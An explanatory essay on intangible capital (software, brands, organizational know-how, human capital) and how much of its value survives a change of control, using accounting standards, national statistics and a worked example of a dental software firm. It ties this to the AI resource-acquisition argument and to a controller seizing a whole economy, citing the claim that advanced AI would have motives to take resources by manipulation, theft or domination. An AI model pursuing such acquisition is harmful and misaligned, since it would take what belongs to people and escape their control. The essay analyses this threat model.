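# Intangible capital's share of modern economies and how much value survives a change of control

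## Resource acquisition, intangible capital and changes of control

Intangible capital is the part of an economy's productive assets that has no physical form, such as software, data, research, designs, brands and organizational know-how. Firms build it as they build factories, by spending money now to produce more later. *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) describes it as information that must be stored in a computer, a document, a person or some other medium before anyone can use it. Official statistics still miss much of it. National accounts do not treat spending on brands or design as investment, according to *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

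A change of control is any event that gives a new party the power to decide what happens to a set of assets. Sales and bankruptcies are common examples, but government decrees and conquests also count. A truck will run for anyone who has the key, but intangible capital is less predictable because some of it depends on people, who can refuse to work for the new controller or leave. How much value survives a change of control matters in practice to buyers, creditors and governments, and it also bears on an argument about advanced artificial intelligence.

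### The resource-acquisition argument

The resource-acquisition argument holds that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to acquire resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), listed resource acquisition among several "drives", or tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), stated the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen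 and Soares, 2016) put the thesis into a mathematical model. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) states most plainly what this means for everyone else, which is that AI systems will have a motive to take others' resources by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. This assumes that what others hold will still be useful once someone has taken it.

The assumption is easy to grant for raw materials. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, named the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and Bostrom claims that an agent with mature technology could turn these to almost any purpose. He adds that agents without an easy way to acquire or convert resources may often find it not worth the effort. But much of what people hold in a modern economy is not raw material. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is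 to win chess games. It would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It could use the computers and money after stealing them, but it would still have to hire the tutor, even if it paid with stolen money, and the tutor's skill would stay in his head.

### A small software firm

A firm that sells appointment-scheduling software to dental clinics might own a small office and the servers in its back room. It would also have its code, a brand that dentists know, a few hundred customers and twenty engineers.

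The office and the servers are tangible capital, meaning physical productive assets. Crouzet and colleagues point out that a physical asset such as a truck cannot drive two routes at once and has a title that identifies its owner. The code, the brand and the customer relationships are intangible capital. The firm can run the same code for one clinic or for a thousand, but so can a competitor who gets hold of it.

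Human capital is people's skill and knowledge, which economists value by the earnings they expect it to bring. At a software firm, the engineers' human capital belongs to them. Some of it, such as fluency in a programming language, would be worth as much at any other employer, but knowing which part of the billing module breaks when a clinic changes its tax number is useful only at their current firm. Crouzet and colleagues count such firm-specific skill among the intangibles. For questions of control, it makes more sense to keep all human capital separate, because control of a firm can change without its engineers' agreement.

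Organizational capital consists of the routines, management practices and working relationships among staff that make the firm more productive than its separate parts. Here it includes the habit of having a second engineer check every code change, and the support desk's knowledge of whom to call at night. Some of this is in manuals, but much of it is tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not fully written down. Twenty equally able engineers hired yesterday and given the same office and code would not have it.

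A new controller might have the keys to the building, legal title, the passwords, or the staff's agreement to keep working. How useful each of these is depends on the asset.

| What the firm has | Kind of capital | What gives a new controller the use of it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Tangible | Keys to occupy it, title to sell it | Very little |
| Servers | Tangible | Keys, plus passwords to run what is on them | Without passwords, the data; a wiped machine still works |
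| Code | Intangible | Passwords or a copy; title (copyright) to stop others from using it | An understanding of why it works as it does |
| Brand | Intangible | Title to the trademark | Dentists' good opinion, if the product gets worse |
| Customers | Intangible | Passwords for the list, title to the contracts | The customers' willingness to renew |
| Engineers' skill | Human | Each engineer's consent | Effort and candour, even from those who stay |
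| Routines | Organizational | The consent of most of the staff at the same time | Whatever depended on the few who left |

Keeping customers after a change of control requires their consent, which no one inside the firm can give. A contract may bind a dental clinic until the end of the year, but after that the dentist decides whether to renew.

A company may list on its balance sheet only what it controls. Under the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), which companies in much of the world follow, a firm controls an asset if it has the power to obtain the future benefits and to restrict other people's access to them. Copyrighted code meets this test. A team of skilled staff usually doesn't, and customer loyalty usually doesn't either unless the firm has legal rights over the relationship or some other way to control it.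 In 2020, the committee that interprets these rules applied the test to a company that had trained employees to serve a particular customer. The company had to treat the training as an expense because employees can leave, even though it could bill the customer for the training.

Technical knowledge can pass the test where the law protects it, for instance through a duty of confidentiality. A new controller can use that protection to stop an engineer from telling a competitor how the billing module works, but not to make her repair the module.

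Staff can still be valuable to a buyer. IFRS 3, the IFRS Foundation's standard on acquisitions, defines an "assembled workforce" as an existing group of employees who let the buyer keep running the business from the first day. A buyer may well pay for this workforce but cannot record it as a separate asset. It must include the amount in goodwill, the part of the purchase price that exceeds the value of everything the buyer can identify, net of debts. The assembled workforce does not include what the employees know. The accounting test is therefore cautious, and it identifies where control is weak but does not measure how often the value is lost.

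### Three meanings of taking control

Taking control of a firm can mean legally owning it, physically possessing it, or being able to make it produce. The same people usually have all three kinds of control, so people don't distinguish between them in everyday speech.

Legal ownership of a firm, possession of its assets and the ability to keep it running can easily end up in different hands. A bank that wins the firm in court owns it from the date of the order, but may spend the next month locked out of the servers because the former head of operations won't give up the passwords. An intruder who downloads the code has a copy but doesn't own it. A buyer may have the deeds, the keys and every password, but lose all twenty engineers when they resign. The software will then run for a while, until a customer reports a fault that none of the remaining staff can find.

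Scholars of natural resources have faced the same difficulty. In 2003, Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso addressed it with a theory of "access", which they defined as the ability to benefit from things, including people and institutions as well as material objects. *Access revisited*, a later introduction to the theory, explains that this ability covers both legal rights and the social and economic relations that determine who actually benefits.

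The resource-acquisition argument requires that an agent be able to make assets produce. A deed helps an agent only because courts, police and trading partners act on it, so it is no use to a controller who has swept those institutions away. Possession is closer to what the argument requires, and it may be enough for a software firm's office and servers. It is often not enough for the rest of the firm, and sometimes the missing part is outside the firm altogether. For example, a dental clinic that subscribes to a scheduling program may use it every day, but under a 2019 decision of the IASB's interpretations committee, such a customer has a service contract rather than a software asset, because the supplier decides when to update the program and what hardware to run it on. Someone who seized the clinic would get a login that works only while the software firm keeps operating.

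### Routes by which control changes

Most of the evidence about changes of control comes from lawful sales. When a business is sold as a going concern, meaning as a working whole, the buyer gets title to everything at once and the seller hands over the keys and passwords. The staff usually still have jobs, and they show their consent by coming to work. IFRS 3 also covers changes of control in which the acquirer pays nothing, such as when a company buys back so many of its own shares that an existing investor ends up in control.

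When a business closes and its creditors want their money, it is sold in pieces. One buyer takes the office, another the servers, and a competitor takes the code and the trademark. Each may have perfect title to an asset in perfect condition, but no buyer acquires the business's routines, because there is no longer a group of people who follow them.

When a business is seized by force or by decree, the new controller takes possession before legal title, the reverse of the usual order, and may gain title later if it also makes the law. Nobody has consulted the engineers, and some of them may be gone before the business reopens.

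Much intangible capital is non-rival, which means that people can use it in many places at once without using it up, so someone can copy it without taking it from its holder. Someone who copies the scheduling code has a working program, and the firm loses only its exclusive hold on it. The copy comes without the trademark, the contracts or the engineers. An agent that wanted only the program might do better to copy it than to take over the firm, along with its payroll and building repairs.

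### Why price and usefulness differ

Even when an asset transfers completely, its value to the recipient may differ from its market price. In accounting, fair value is the price that an asset would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants. Entity-specific value is the present value of the cash that a particular holder expects from using the asset and eventually disposing of it. The IASB's definition of entity-specific value counts only cash. For an agent with other aims, the equivalent measure is how far the asset advances those aims.

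Suppose a dental software company's trademark would sell for $2 million. A competitor might pay that much because it expects dentists who trust the name to bring in $3 million. Another might pay the same amount to retire the name and move its customers to other products. IFRS 3 requires a buyer that doesn't intend to use an acquired asset to value it as if market participants would put it to its best use, so the value in the accounts may not show whether the brand is still in use.

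If an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, owned the trademark and the servers in the back room, it could put the servers to work at once. The brand would be useful only as a source of money for more servers, so its value to the agent would be what it could earn if the software business kept going or what it would sell for, whichever is larger. Even with no interest in dentistry, the agent could use nearly all of the brand's value if a buyer were willing to pay $2 million.

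That result depends on other people carrying on as before. A buyer pays for the name because clinics are open, dentists remember it and courts will stop an impostor from using it. The result also depends on the product. According to the IFRS Foundation, the owner of a trademark can transfer it only by also transferring everything the new owner needs to make a product indistinguishable from the old one, which can include unpatented know-how. The brand itself is worth nothing to an agent that wants digits of pi, and nobody is left to pay the $2 million for it if the engineers have scattered or if the same agent has also taken over the clinics and the competitors.

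The usable fraction of an asset is the share of its prior value that a new controller can use for its own goals. This fraction is high for the servers in both situations, but for the brand it can be close to one or close to zero, even though the trademark certificate is the same. An estimate for a whole economy cannot just add up market prices, because each price assumes that the rest of the economy is still there to trade with.

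## How much economies invest in intangibles

Whole economies are never sold, so economists have no purchase price to work from and usually measure an economy's intangible capital by what it cost to build. They add up what firms and governments spent, decide how much of the spending had a lasting effect, and subtract an allowance for depreciation. Much of this spending happens inside firms and leaves few records. If the support manager at the dental software firm spends a month working out a better night rota, the firm gains some organizational capital, but the only record of its cost is her salary.

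### From spending to investment

The standard method comes from Corrado, Hulten and Sichel's *Measuring Capital and Technology* (2005). They define investment as any use of resources that reduces consumption now in order to increase it later, so a training course counts as investment just as a lathe does. The definition does not specify how much later, so they calculated figures both for spending whose benefits last at least one year and for spending whose benefits last at least three.

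Company accounts mostly treat such spending as a running cost, like electricity. Suppose the dental software firm sells $10 million of subscriptions in a year and pays its own staff $1 million to improve the way it works. The firm's output is $10 million if the $1 million counts as a running cost, but $11 million if it counts as an investment, because the firm has also made $1 million of organizational capital for its own use. Treating the spending as an investment also raises profit by $1 million but leaves wages the same, so the workers' share of output falls. For US business outside farming in 1998–2000, published output was 89% to 91% of Corrado, Hulten and Sichel's figure, which included the missing intangibles. A labour share of 65% in the published figures would be 58% or 59% in theirs.

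They sorted intangibles into three groups. Computerized information is software and databases. Innovative property covers scientific research and development (R&D), films, books, designs and new financial products. Economic competencies are brands, staff training and organizational structure. The table gives their estimates for US business, with the second group split in two and brands on a separate line.

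| Type of intangible | Spending per year, 1998–2000 | Part that counts as investment | In national accounts today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and databases | $154 billion | $125–155 billion | Yes |
| Scientific R&D, including mineral exploration | $201 billion | $201 billion | Yes |
| Films, books, designs, financial products | $223 billion | $180–225 billion | Partly; not design |
| Brands | $235 billion | $70–140 billion | No |
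| Training and organizational structure | $407 billion | $365 billion | No |
| Total | $1,220 billion | $940–1,085 billion | |

The total was at least as large as US business spending on equipment and structures in those years. The official figures of the time included only about $205 billion of it, mostly software, which US statisticians had begun to count as investment in 1999, before they added R&D.

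### Estimates from pay and advertising

Even the official software figure rests partly on a guess. For programs that firms write for themselves, US statisticians assumed that people in the relevant occupations spent half their time on development, and counted that share of their pay. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel applied the same reasoning to executives and managers, who received almost 22% of US private payroll in 2000. Managers spend some of their time changing how the firm works, which should make it more productive for years. The economists assumed that this took one-fifth of managers' time, a fraction they called "admittedly arbitrary", and arrived at about $210 billion a year. One-tenth would have given $105 billion, and one-third nearly $350 billion. The economists also counted $81 billion in fees to management consultants.

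Because the measure is cost, a manager whose reorganization fails adds as much to the total as an equally paid one whose reorganization works.

Estimates of brand investment start from spending on advertising and market research. The effects of most advertising fade quickly. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel drew on a 1994 study of twenty industries, which found that the effects were gone within a year in six of them. They therefore counted about 60% of brand spending as investment under the one-year cutoff and about 30% under the three-year cutoff. They acknowledged that firms generally advertise to take customers from competitors. Two firms can each spend heavily on their brands and end up with the market shares they started with. Someone who took over both would have little use for the spending that had cancelled out.

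The evidence on training is firmer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed employers in 1994 and 1995 and estimated that training cost $106 billion a year, including the wages of staff while they trained.

Later databases have better data on work that firms do for themselves. EUKLEMS & INTANProd's *Methods and data description* (2021), which covers the EU, the US, Japan and the UK, introduced micro-level estimates of in-house spending on organizational capital, brands, design and training. Such data can give a better picture of how many people do this work and what they earn, but researchers must still decide how much of a manager's time goes into building something lasting, because payroll records don't show this.

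### From yearly investment to a stock

To turn yearly investment into a stock of capital, economists use the perpetual inventory formula:

stock(t) = (1 − d) × stock(t − 1) + new investment

Here d is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock that loses its usefulness each year. If investment is the same every year, the stock grows until the yearly loss equals yearly investment. The stock then equals yearly investment divided by d.

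For individual companies, many researchers follow the method in *Intangible capital and the investment-q relation* (Peters and Taylor, 2017). The paper counts 30% of a firm's selling, general and administrative expenses, excluding R&D, as investment in organizational capital, and depreciates the stock by 20% a year. It counts only a fraction because these expenses include rent and legal fees as well as managers' pay and advertising.

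A firm with overhead of 100 a year therefore invests 30. If it starts from nothing, its stock of intangible capital is 30 after one year, 54 after two and about 101 after five. The stock levels off at 150, which is 30 divided by the depreciation rate of 0.2. If all of the overhead counted as investment, the stock would level off at 500, but the firm would be the same and a buyer would get nothing more.

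The evidence for the 30% figure is thin. *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices* (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2020) traced it to a 2008 study by Hulten and Hao of the income statements of six pharmaceutical firms. That study took the share of each expense that counts as investment from Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, so the company-level and economy-wide figures are not independent checks on each other. Other researchers have used different values, such as Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Sim, who counted 20% of overhead as investment in 2013.

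Ewens and colleagues looked for the share that best fitted market prices. They got 27% using values from 1,521 acquisitions and 479 bankruptcies, and 45% using the share prices of listed companies. The capital stocks they calculated from the acquisition and bankruptcy data did better in later tests. In one, firms with a large estimated stock of organizational capital were more likely to warn investors that they might lose key staff.

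| Share of overhead that counts as investment | Steady stock from overhead of 100 a year, at 20% depreciation | Who uses or estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | Falato and colleagues |
| 27% | 135 | Ewens and colleagues, from acquisitions and bankruptcies |
| 30% | 150 | Peters and Taylor |
| 45% | 225 | Ewens and colleagues, from share prices |
| 100% | 500 | Upper limit |

The 20% depreciation rate is also an assumption. Ewens and colleagues knew of no direct estimate for organizational capital, and they could not easily produce one because most firms' overhead changes little from year to year. If a firm spends a steady 100 a year on overhead, counting 30% of it as investment and depreciating the stock at 20% a year gives a stock of 150, but so does counting 45% and depreciating at 30%. If investment then stopped, as it might after a hostile change of control, the first stock would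 fall to 77 after three years and the second to 51.

R&D raises a similar problem. By convention, all R&D spending counts as investment, including spending on projects that failed. Researchers often assume that the resulting capital depreciates by 15% a year when they have no estimate for the industry, but Ewens and colleagues estimated a rate of 33% using data from acquisitions and bankruptcies. If a firm spends 100 a year on R&D, its stock of R&D capital levels off at 667 at the lower rate and 303 at the higher one.

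Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2009) estimated in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* that published US data for 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of annual intangible investment and more than $3 trillion of intangible capital. The missing capital was therefore worth only about four years of the missing investment.

### What 29 economies invested in 2025

WIPO and Italy's Luiss Business School apply this method across countries every year. In their July 2026 edition, they report that intangible investment in 29 economies passed $10 trillion in 2025. That was 12.8% of those economies' combined GDP, compared with 11.8% for tangible investment. Since 2008, intangible investment has grown by 3.5% a year after inflation, and tangible investment by about 1%.

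| Economy | Intangible investment, % of GDP | Tangible investment, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| France | 15.2 | 11.1 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Japan (2024) | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| India (2023, formal sector) | 10 | 19.3 |
| Philippines (2022) | 4.4 | 20 |
| All 29 economies | 12.8 | 11.8 |

The US has a large effect on the average because it makes nearly half of the sample's intangible investment. That investment equals 15.6% of US GDP, which implies that the US accounts for about two-fifths of the sample's combined GDP. Several of the other 28 economies, including France and the UK, invest more in intangibles than in tangibles, but as a group the 28 would average roughly 11% of GDP for intangibles and 13% for tangibles.

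The sample also does not yet include some very large economies, such as China and South Korea. It covers about 57% of world GDP at market exchange rates, or around 45% by WIPO's figure, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Tangible investment is well ahead of intangible investment in all three middle-income economies in the sample (Brazil, India and the Philippines), so adding China would probably move the balance toward tangibles.

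Tangible investment also leaves out housing. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights 2025* (2025), the previous edition, defined it as physical assets such as machinery, equipment and buildings, but excluded residential buildings. That makes sense in a study of what businesses use for production, but a party that took control of a whole country would hold its houses too. Intangible investment exceeds tangible investment by only one percentage point of GDP, and rich countries typically spend several points on housing, so including it would put tangibles ahead.

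Organizational capital was the largest type of intangible investment in 2023, at over 30% of the total. R&D followed at nearly 21%, then software and data at around 18%, brands at around 15% and design at 11%, with training and other small items making up the rest. Official investment statistics leave out about 62% of the total, including organizational capital, which is one of the hardest types to measure. The only large types they include are R&D and software.

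The mix of intangible investment varies widely between countries. Organizational capital makes up 35.1% of it in the US but only 8.8% in Japan, where R&D is by far the largest type. Such low investment in organization would be surprising in a country whose manufacturers are famous for their production routines, so part of the gap may come from how it is measured. Estimates based on managers' pay make a country appear to have less organizational capital if its managers earn less or if ordinary staff do much of the work of improving how firms run.

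### The revival of physical investment

Tangible investment has started to recover. In the 24 economies with quarterly data (22 EU members, the UK and the US), it grew by 3.2% a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 5.5% for intangibles. WIPO attributes much of the recovery to AI-related investment in data centers, semiconductors and the power systems that run them. Investment in ordinary structures such as hospitals, schools and transport is still weak in most rich countries. The US accounts for roughly 62% of private AI-related capital spending worldwide.

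Data centers and chips would be useful to almost any new controller, so the AI boom is adding to the part of the capital stock that is easiest to take over. WIPO expects a second, slower wave of investment, this time in intangibles, as firms reorganize their data, skills and processes around AI, and expects the lasting economic effect to come from that wave. Outside technology companies, most of this reorganization is still at an early stage. US intangible investment grew by 4.4% in real terms in 2025, but WIPO could not determine how much of the growth was due to AI.

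AI could also make intangible investment harder to measure. Estimates based on pay will fall if a program or a management study takes fewer paid hours to produce, even if the result is just as good.

### How much the totals depend on assumptions

WIPO's estimates can change substantially between editions of its report. The 2025 edition put Germany's intangible investment in 2024 at $602 billion, and the 2026 edition put it at $695 billion, 15% higher. The 2025 edition also showed Japan's tangible investment growing faster than its intangible investment over the previous decade, while the 2026 edition shows the reverse. The headline total rose from $7.6 trillion for 2024 to over $10 trillion for 2025, but little of that increase was growth. The earlier figure left out Japan, Brazil and India, for which WIPO had no 2024 data, and the later one includes them and adds Canada and the Philippines.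 These five economies account for about $1.6 trillion of the difference.

Intangible investment's lead over tangible investment across the 29 economies depends heavily on the estimate of organizational capital. If organizational capital makes up 30% of intangible investment, it comes to about 3.8% of GDP. An estimate one-quarter lower would remove nearly all of the lead, and Corrado, Hulten and Sichel allowed a much wider range than that for managers' time. The US result is less sensitive to this estimate. Organizational capital there is about 5.5% of GDP, and excluding all of it would leave intangible and tangible investment almost equal, at around 10% of GDP each. Counting only the intangibles included in official statistics would leave intangible investment at about 5% of GDP across the 29 economies.

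Growth rates after inflation also depend on the price index used for intangibles. Organizational capital and most other in-house intangibles have no market price from which to build one, so Corrado, Hulten and Sichel tried two substitutes for the years 1995 to 2002. Counting intangibles raised measured US output growth by 0.25 percentage points a year when they used the general price of business output, but by only 0.01 points when they used labour costs.

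The long-run direction looks more secure. In every economy the 2026 edition covers, intangible investment is a larger share of GDP than it was in 1995. An arbitrary fraction that stays the same from year to year changes the level of an estimate much more than its trend. Similarly, an error in the 30% used in the Peters and Taylor convention scales every firm's stock equally, so it matters little when researchers only rank similar firms, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know how much capital there is to take.

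Investment shares also exaggerate how much of the existing capital is intangible, because most buildings and many machines outlast most software and advertising. Suppose intangibles lose 20% of their value a year and tangibles 5%, in an economy that does not grow. Investing 12.8% of GDP a year in intangibles would sustain a stock worth 64% of GDP, while investing 11.8% in tangibles would sustain one worth 236%. Intangibles would make up about a fifth of the capital even though they received just over half of the investment.

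## How much of company value and national wealth is intangible

Estimates of intangibles based on share prices are much higher than those based on past spending. Ocean Tomo estimates that intangible assets made up about 92% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at the end of 2025, up from 17% in 1975. Other published estimates are closer to half. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as intangible and in the total used for comparison.

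### A residual from share prices

Ocean Tomo is a consultancy that values patents and other intellectual property for clients, and J.S. Held's *Ocean Tomo Releases 2025 Intangible Asset Market Value Study Results* (2026), the press release for the study, also promotes that service. The firm has a commercial interest in a high figure, but its method is simple. It subtracts the companies' net tangible assets (tangible assets minus debts) from the market value of their shares and counts the remainder as intangible, so the 92% does not depend on valuations of individual patents or brands.

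Suppose a company has tangible assets of 50 and debts of 40, and its shares are worth 60. Its net tangible assets are 10, which leaves a residual of 50, or 83% of the value of the shares. Lenders also have a claim on the business, so the value of the whole business (its enterprise value) is the shares plus the debt, or 100. The residual is 50% of that.

The company could change the first percentage without changing how it operates, by borrowing money to buy back some of its shares or by issuing shares to repay debt.

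| Debt | Value of shares | Net tangible assets | Residual | Residual as % of shares | Residual as % of whole business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 83% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | −10 | 50 | 125% | 50% |

The *Global Intangible Finance Tracker (GIFT™)* (2025), from the brand-valuation consultancy Brand Finance, also calculates a residual but expresses it as a share of the value of the whole business, including debt. That share is 82% for the S&P 500, 78% for the US market as a whole and 58% for listed companies worldwide. Debt could explain the entire difference between the two S&P 500 figures, which would agree if the companies' debts were about 11% of their total value.

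The choice of companies can matter even more. WIPO's *The Value of Corporate Intangible Assets Worldwide Approaches USD 100 Trillion* (2026) uses Brand Finance's data, but its country ranking includes only the 15 companies in each country with the most intangible value. The intangible share of company value in China is 73.8% in this ranking and 31% in Brand Finance's figures for the whole Chinese market. For the US, the two figures are 91.8% and 78%.

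### What else ends up in the residual

Intangible value measured as a residual changes whenever investors change their minds. Brand Finance estimates that Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, lost 67% of its intangible value in a year, the main reason Denmark's intangible share fell from 82% to 67%. The company still knew how to make drugs, but investors had become more worried about competition, its new products, its change of chief executive and US drug prices.

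Banks' intangible share rose instead, from 13% of their value in 2024 to 24% in 2025, which Brand Finance attributes to digital services. Higher share prices alone would have been enough to produce this increase. Suppose banks were worth 100 in 2024, of which 87 was tangible. If their market value rose to 114.5 and their tangible assets stayed the same, their intangible value would rise from 13 to 27.5, or 24% of the total. Banks' market capitalization actually rose by 21%, more than the 14.5% in this example.

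The same arithmetic can also hide large losses. Ocean Tomo says it needs to explain why the S&P 500's intangible share stayed near 90% from 2020 to 2025 even though interest rates rose sharply. But a share that high changes little when stock prices move. If tangible assets are 10 and market value falls from 100 to 80, intangible value falls by more than a fifth, from 90 to 70, but the intangible share only slips from 90% to 87.5%.

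Some of the residual is physical. Brand Finance estimates the intangible value of the oil company Saudi Aramco at $1.2 trillion, one of the ten highest in the world. WIPO attributes the oil industry's high figures to its exploration technology and operational expertise. But company accounts generally record oil fields at the cost of finding and developing them, which can be far less than the oil is worth, so much of Aramco's residual is probably oil.

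Other intangible value comes from legal privileges. WIPO lists Salik, which collects road tolls in Dubai, as 105.7% intangible. The figure exceeds 100% only because Salik owes more than its tangible assets are worth. Its main asset is a government concession to charge drivers, which is intangible but is not know-how. The concession would be worth little to a new controller if the government stopped enforcing it.

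### Estimates from cost and from merger prices

Crouzet and colleagues estimate the intangible capital of US public firms from past spending, using the 30% convention for overhead, and compare it with the firms' property, plant and equipment. The ratio of intangible to tangible assets stayed between 0.75 and 1.1 from 1975 to 2021, so intangibles made up between 43% and 52% of the total. Intangibles grew faster than tangibles in the 1990s and early 2000s but stopped doing so around 2005. Ocean Tomo's figures, converted to the same kind of ratio, rise from 0.2 in 1975 to 11.5 in 2025.

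If the ratio of intangible to tangible capital is one when 30% of overhead is counted as investment, counting 20% would lower the ratio to 0.67 and the intangible share from 50% to 40%. Counting 45% would raise the ratio to 1.5 and the share to 60%. Even counting all overhead would raise the share only to 77%.

Mergers provide a useful check because the buyer has to divide the purchase price among the acquired assets, usually after examining the target's records closely. Chicago Booth Review's *Nvidia’s Most Valuable Asset Is Not on Its Balance Sheet* (2026) reports on a working paper by Kepler, McClure and Stewart, who collected these valuations from nearly 21,000 deals between 2002 and 2024. Intangibles now make up over half of the value of the acquired assets, up from about a third in the early 2000s. Customer data alone account for about 23%, or more than $1.1 trillion. This implies total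 acquired assets of roughly $4.8 trillion, but the deals were worth about $15 trillion, so the percentages probably leave out goodwill, where buyers record what they paid for the workforce.

Estimates based on merger prices and on past spending therefore both put intangibles at around half. Neither covers the whole economy. The merger estimates cover only acquired companies, which may have more valuable customer lists than others, and those based on spending cover only listed firms.

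### Separating intangible capital from rents

A firm's market value can exceed the cost of its capital either because researchers have missed some of its intangible capital or because investors are paying for rents, which are profits above the normal return on capital. Rents can come from market power or a legal privilege, for example.

Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, estimated how much each contributes. They started with a ratio called average Q, which is a firm's market value, including its debt, divided by the cost of replacing its physical capital. They compared it with marginal q, the value to the firm of one more unit of physical capital. The two would be equal in a firm that had only physical capital and earned no rents. In a firm with intangibles and rents, average Q is higher, and the gap has three parts:

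Q − q = rents on physical capital + installed intangibles + rents on intangibles

Suppose a firm's physical capital would cost 100 to replace and its intangible capital 20. The physical capital has to earn 12 a year to cover depreciation and give investors a normal return. The intangible capital has to earn 6 a year, or 30% of its replacement cost, because it depreciates much faster. If the firm earns 20% more than this on both, the excess earnings, or rents, are 2.4 a year on physical capital and 1.2 on intangibles. If investors will pay 25 times annual rents, these add 60 and 30 to the value of the firm.

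| Part of the firm's market value | Value | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | 100 | |
| Installed intangibles | 20 | 18% |
| Rents on physical capital | 60 | 55% |
| Rents on intangibles | 30 | 27% |
| Total | 210 | 100% |

Measured as a residual, intangibles would make up 110 of the 210, even though the firm has only 20 of intangible capital. The intangibles earn half as much rent as the physical capital, despite costing only a fifth as much, because the model assumes the same percentage markup on the yearly cost of each type of capital.

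For a firm that grows at a steady rate, the general formula is:

Q − q = (μ − 1)R₁ / (r − g) + S × q₂ + (μ − 1)R₂S / (r − g)

R₁ and R₂ are the yearly costs of using one unit of physical and intangible capital, S is the amount of intangible capital per unit of physical capital, and μ is the firm's earnings divided by the total yearly cost of its capital. The discount rate is r, the growth rate is g, and the value of one more unit of intangible capital is q₂. In the example, μ is 1.2, S is 0.2, r − g is 4%, and both q and q₂ are 1. Crouzet and Eberly took profits, investment and capital stocks from the data and chose r − g so that the model matched observed market values.

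They first applied the model to US nonfinancial corporations, using official data in which intangibles are only R&D, software that firms write for themselves, and artistic works. In 2015, rents on physical capital made up 61% of the gap, rents on intangibles 25%, and the intangible capital itself about 14%. Market value averaged about 2.5 times physical capital between 2001 and 2017. If the 2015 shares held throughout that period, rents were about half of these corporations' market value and intangible capital about 8%.

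A broader definition of intangibles changes this result considerably. When Crouzet and Eberly added organizational capital for listed companies, again using 30% of overhead, the two intangible terms' share of the post-2001 gap rose from 39% to 69%. Estimated rents fell by roughly half as a share of value added. The effect was largest in their consumer sector, mostly retailers and wholesalers, where rents fell from 12.4% of value added to 2.7%. If researchers count a supermarket chain's logistics as an intangible asset, for example, profits that had looked like rents look like a return on know-how.

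Even with the broader definition, the 69% includes rents on intangibles as well as capital. Crouzet and Eberly estimate that these rents alone account for a quarter to a half of the gap, depending on how broadly they define intangibles.

### What rents depend on

Market power is one possible source of the rents in this model. Diminishing returns to scale are another, because earlier investments then earn more than the latest one. A port, for example, might put its first cranes beside the deepest water and later ones in worse places. Crouzet and Eberly cannot tell the two sources apart in their data. They calculate that fairly mild diminishing returns, in which doubling all inputs raises output by about 93%, could account for most of the rents without much market power.

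Whether rents survive a change of control depends on where they come from. A port's deep water is a physical advantage that ships can use whoever is in charge. A drug patent earns rents because courts stop other companies from making the drug. Without those courts, a new controller that holds the factory can still make the drug, but so can anyone else with the recipe and the equipment.

Rents from market power, like the dental software company's trademark, lose their value to a controller that also takes over the customers, because high prices then only move money between the controller's own accounts. If the 90 of rents in the example above came entirely from high prices, a controller of the whole economy would gain only the 120 of physical and intangible capital. An estimate of the usable fraction therefore has to treat rents separately from capital.

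### Human capital in national wealth

Company value leaves out most human capital because workers keep their wages. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) includes it in estimates of national wealth for 151 countries. Human capital made up 60% of the total in 2020. Produced capital, such as factories, roads and urban land, made up 32%, renewable natural capital (mostly farmland) 6%, and fossil fuels and minerals 2%. The accounts don't list intangibles separately and count intellectual property as produced capital, so the 32% is not all physical.

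The World Bank values human capital as the present value of what today's workers can expect to earn. It uses more than 1,500 household and labour force surveys to estimate earnings by age, sex and education. A 30-year-old man's expected pay at 50, for example, is what 50-year-old men with the same education earn now. The World Bank adjusts for the chances that a person will be alive and employed, and scales the results to match total labour income in the national accounts. It stops counting at age 65, assumes that general wage levels do not grow, and discounts future earnings by 4% a year.

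Under these rules, a 25-year-old engineer who is certain to earn $100,000 a year until 65, with no wage growth, has human capital of $1.98 million. For a 45-year-old with the same salary, the figure is $1.36 million. If pay rose by 2% a year, the younger engineer's human capital would be $2.70 million, or 36% more.

The World Bank's estimates of human capital leave out unpaid work at home and people who are not in the workforce. They also depend heavily on where people work. Human capital per person is about $331,000 in rich OECD countries, more than 60 times the $5,200 in low-income countries. Education and health explain some of the gap, but a nurse or welder who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much without learning anything new. Part of measured human capital therefore depends on the employers, equipment and institutions around the worker, and a new controller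 could lose that part even if every worker stayed.

Older statements that most of the world's wealth is "intangible" may refer to a different calculation. In the 2006 and 2011 editions of its wealth reports, the World Bank measured human capital only as part of a residual that it called intangible capital. Such a residual is usually total wealth, estimated from future consumption, minus produced and natural capital, so it includes the errors in all of these estimates.

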